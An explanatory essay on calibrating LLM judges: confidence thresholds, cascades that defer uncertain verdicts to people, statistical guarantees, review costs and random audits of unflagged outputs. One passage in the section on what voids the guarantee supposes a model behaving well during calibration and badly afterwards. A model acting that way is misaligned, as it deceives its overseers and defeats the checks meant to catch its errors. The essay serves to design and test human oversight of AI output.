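In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed a way to decide when a judge's verdict is safe to accept. The judges compared pairs of summaries or chatbot replies written by other models.

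The method first simulates several human annotators by giving the judge the same comparison up to five times, each time with a different set of example choices, ideally from a different person. It then averages the probabilities the judge assigns to each option and uses the higher average as the confidence score, so confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

Next, the program sets the threshold using a calibration set, a sample of comparisons with known human choices (500 in the main experiments). It starts with a very high threshold and gradually lowers it. At each level, it counts how often the judge disagreed with people on comparisons above the threshold, and calculates an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. It stops lowering the threshold before this bound exceeds the permitted rate, $\alpha$.

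A cheap judge decides the comparisons on which its confidence is above its threshold. The rest go to a stronger judge with its own threshold, and any that fall below that threshold go to a third. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict, and a team could send those cases to people.

For an accepted verdict, the guarantee is

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people}\mid\text{verdict accepted})\ge 1-\alpha.$$

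The guarantee can fail if the calibration sample happens to be unrepresentative, but the user can limit how often this happens. With failures limited to 10% and a target agreement of 85%, the system met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of a chatbot dataset and accepted 63.2% of the comparisons. GPT-4 alone, with the lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration sample and no confidence bound, met the target in only 54.4% of splits.

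The guarantee holds with almost any confidence score, so a team could use one based on unstable self-judgments. But with a poor score, the system would accept few verdicts and send most of the work to people.

### What the guarantee covers and what voids it

The guarantee covers average agreement with people on data like the calibration set. It doesn't cover any particular verdict or mean the people were right. Agreement is also harder to interpret when people disagree with one another. According to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), combining their ratings into one label can then make LLM judges seem to match or surpass humans. In Jung and colleagues' study, people agreed with one another less on the comparisons the system left undecided (81.5%) than on those it judged (90.2%).

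A new judge model, a changed prompt or a different kind of request can void the guarantee, because the calibration set no longer represents the work. When Jung and colleagues calibrated the method on some chatbots' replies and tested it on replies from others, it still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, but this was a mild change and the judges stayed the same. Badshah and colleagues list strategic behaviour among the limits of *SCOPE*. A model that behaved well during calibration and badly afterwards would make the threshold meaningless.

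Guarantees also differ in whether they hold on average or for a particular threshold. *SCOPE* keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below $\alpha$ on average over many calibration samples. It allows at most $\alpha m-1$ errors among the $m$ verdicts accepted in the calibration set, or 19 errors among 200 verdicts with a 10% limit. A team that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold meets that limit can allow only 12 errors, by the standard exact bound for proportions.

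In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Badshah, Emami and Sajjad use this stricter bound and add a step before human review. If the judge isn't confident, the program searches the web and asks the judge again with the results in the prompt. Cases that remain uncertain are meant to go to a person, although the experiments didn't include human review.

In one test, Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. When up to 20% of accepted verdicts were allowed to be wrong, adding the web search step raised the share of verdicts the system accepted from 7% to 82%. When the limit was 10%, the system accepted only 2% even with web results, so a strict guarantee can leave people with nearly all of the work.

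The limit also applies to wrong verdicts rather than wrong answers. Suppose a system accepts 80 passes and 20 fails, and the only errors are ten wrong passes. The verdict error rate is 10%, but 12.5% of the answers that passed are wrong. A team that cares about the answers that get through should measure the error rate among unflagged outputs.

### Two thresholds on 500 outputs

In this invented example, a team has 500 labelled patches, of which 60 (12%) are broken. The team's combined score estimates the chance that each patch is broken. Each review takes 24 minutes, and for now we assume that reviewers recognise every broken patch they read.

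| | Review at 40% or higher | Review at 15% or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Patches flagged | 50 | 125 |
| Reviewers' hours | 20 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 45 |
| Errors missed | 30 | 15 |
| Error rate among unflagged patches | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| 95% interval for that rate | 4.7% to 9.4% | 2.4% to 6.5% |

The lower threshold finds 15 more errors for 30 more hours of work, or two hours per additional error, compared with 40 minutes per error at the higher threshold. The lower threshold is worth using if the team loses more than two hours to each missed error and has enough reviewers. If reviewers can check at most 10% of outputs, only the higher threshold is feasible.

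Neither threshold would satisfy a rule that at most 5% of unflagged patches may be broken. The estimate of 4.0% is below that limit, but the true rate could be 6.5%. The team needs more labelled patches or a lower threshold.

Trying dozens of thresholds and keeping the one that looks best would also make these figures too optimistic, because some thresholds will do well by luck. The team should check the chosen threshold on a separate set of labelled patches.

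### What false alarms cost

Reviewers may pay less attention when most warnings turn out to be false. In the example, 40% of the flagged patches are fine at the higher threshold and 64% are fine at the lower one. Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of broken patches in the first case but only 70% in the second, after many false alarms. They would then catch about 29 errors at the higher threshold and 32 at the lower one, which is only three more for the extra 30 hours of review. A team can check for this by occasionally adding patches with known faults to the queue and recording how many the reviewers find.

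*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a better score can reduce false alarms. In the paper's system, a language model classifies online content, and doubtful cases go to human moderators. A small statistical model uses token probabilities, the language model's stated confidence and whether it called the case inconclusive to estimate whether each classification is right.

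We can work out the counts from the published scores for GPT-4o mini on one text dataset. The model got 150 of about 900 classifications wrong. The single signal that takes the least compute, the gap between the two most probable answers, flagged 331 cases for human review and caught 117 errors. The combined score flagged 148 cases and caught 105 errors. It missed 12 more errors than the single signal but cut unnecessary reviews from 214 to 43.

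Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an undetected error. Accepting every classification without review costs as much as 150 undetected errors. Using the single signal to select outputs for review raises that to about 245, while using the combined score lowers it to about 140. The paper reports a larger saving because its formula includes both a cost for each missed error and a saving for each caught one, which counts the same benefit twice. When reviews are this expensive, even a good signal may save little. Where a missed error could cost a hundred times as much as a review, far more false alarms are acceptable.

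### Stable decisions without enough evidence

A judge can give the same verdict every time even when the work lacks the information needed to justify it. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) checks stability and evidence separately in automated job interviews. The study used 540 invented answers that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations.

For the evidence check, a model assesses a candidate's answer against three criteria. For each one, it decides whether the answer shows that the candidate meets it, shows bad practice, or doesn't contain enough information to tell. A program then checks that any supporting quotation appears in the answer. The system recommends advancing the candidate only if all three criteria have verified positive evidence, and recommends rejection if any has verified negative evidence. Otherwise it defers the decision.

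For the stability check, the model assesses three differently worded versions of the same answer. If another annotation step finds that the versions mean the same thing, the model must recommend either advancing all three or rejecting all three. If its recommendations differ, the system defers all three. The wording changes between judgments, so this isn't instability in the strict sense.

Before the stability check, 195 of the 216 recommendations in the final test were to advance or reject, and eight of those differed from the reference decisions. The check deferred 11 of the 195, but only one of the 11 had differed from the reference. The other ten came from five sets in which the system had recommended advancing two versions and deferred the third. Because the check required all three recommendations to match, it deferred the other two as well.

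The same check looked more useful in an earlier validation round, where 11 of the 26 decisions it deferred differed from the reference. A threshold that works on one sample can therefore produce mostly false alarms on the next. The reference decisions came largely from AI annotations, so some of these differences may not be real errors.

The two checks call for different responses. If an answer lacks evidence, a human reviewer reading it will have no more to go on than the model did, so it makes more sense to ask the candidate another question. If the answer contains the evidence but the decision keeps changing, a reviewer can help by reading it. For a patch, missing evidence could mean nobody has run the tests, and running them would be better than asking for a third verdict.

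Reviewers may not be able to settle every unstable case. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) distinguishes a judge's ignorance from real disagreement among people, which more labels can't remove. The task was to predict the distribution of labels that 100 people had given to sentence pairs. Sending experts the 10% of items with the highest estimated ignorance reduced the prediction error by 15.0 units, compared with 8.2 for the items with the highest total uncertainty. However, choosing the items with the fewest existing labels did almost as well, reducing the error by 14.3 units.

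### Auditing the unflagged work

The team's records should list an output below the threshold as "unreviewed" instead of "approved". Even agreement between two different models leaves many errors unflagged. For *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), DeepSeek and Claude judged 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. Without seeing the verdicts, a researcher labelled those 252 and a random 252 of the 2,748 responses on which the judges agreed. The published rates imply that the judges were both wrong on about 150 of the 2,748, more than half of DeepSeek's errors. Two verdicts from one model would probably share even more mistakes.

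In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of answers about Indian financial regulation, a person upheld only 57 of 64 verdicts (89.1%) on which two judge models had agreed. Because the sample is so small, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 21%.

The audit sample has to be random. If reviewers choose unflagged outputs that look suspicious, they may find more errors, but they can't estimate how many remain. When reviewers find $x$ errors in a random sample of $n$ from $U$ unflagged outputs, the estimated number of missed errors is

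$$U\times\frac{x}{n}.$$

Suppose the team uses the lower threshold on 2,000 new patches and leaves 1,500 unflagged. It audits 100 of those and finds four broken, which suggests that about 60 of the 1,500 are. The 95% interval is about 24 to 148. At 24 minutes per patch, the audit takes 40 hours, on top of 200 hours for the 500 flagged patches, so the team has to include it in the review budget from the start.

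Audited patches can also go into the next calibration set, but they need more weight than the flagged ones. Each audited patch here represents 15 unflagged patches, while each flagged patch represents only itself. Without these weights, the model's work would look much worse than it is, and the threshold would be wrong.

A new model needs its own calibration. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators justify sharing a calibration between models rather than share one by default. When a model judges its own work, an update changes both the work and the judge, so the team needs new outputs as well as new verdicts.

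Changes outside the model may be less disruptive. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months and found that many of the top results had changed. The old thresholds still kept the error rate below every target they tested, but the judge and the answers had not changed. Between full calibrations, a team can rerun its judging prompt each week on a small fixed set of patches. If the flip rate or average score moves well outside its usual range, the provider may have changed the model, and the team should collect new labels before relying on the old threshold.
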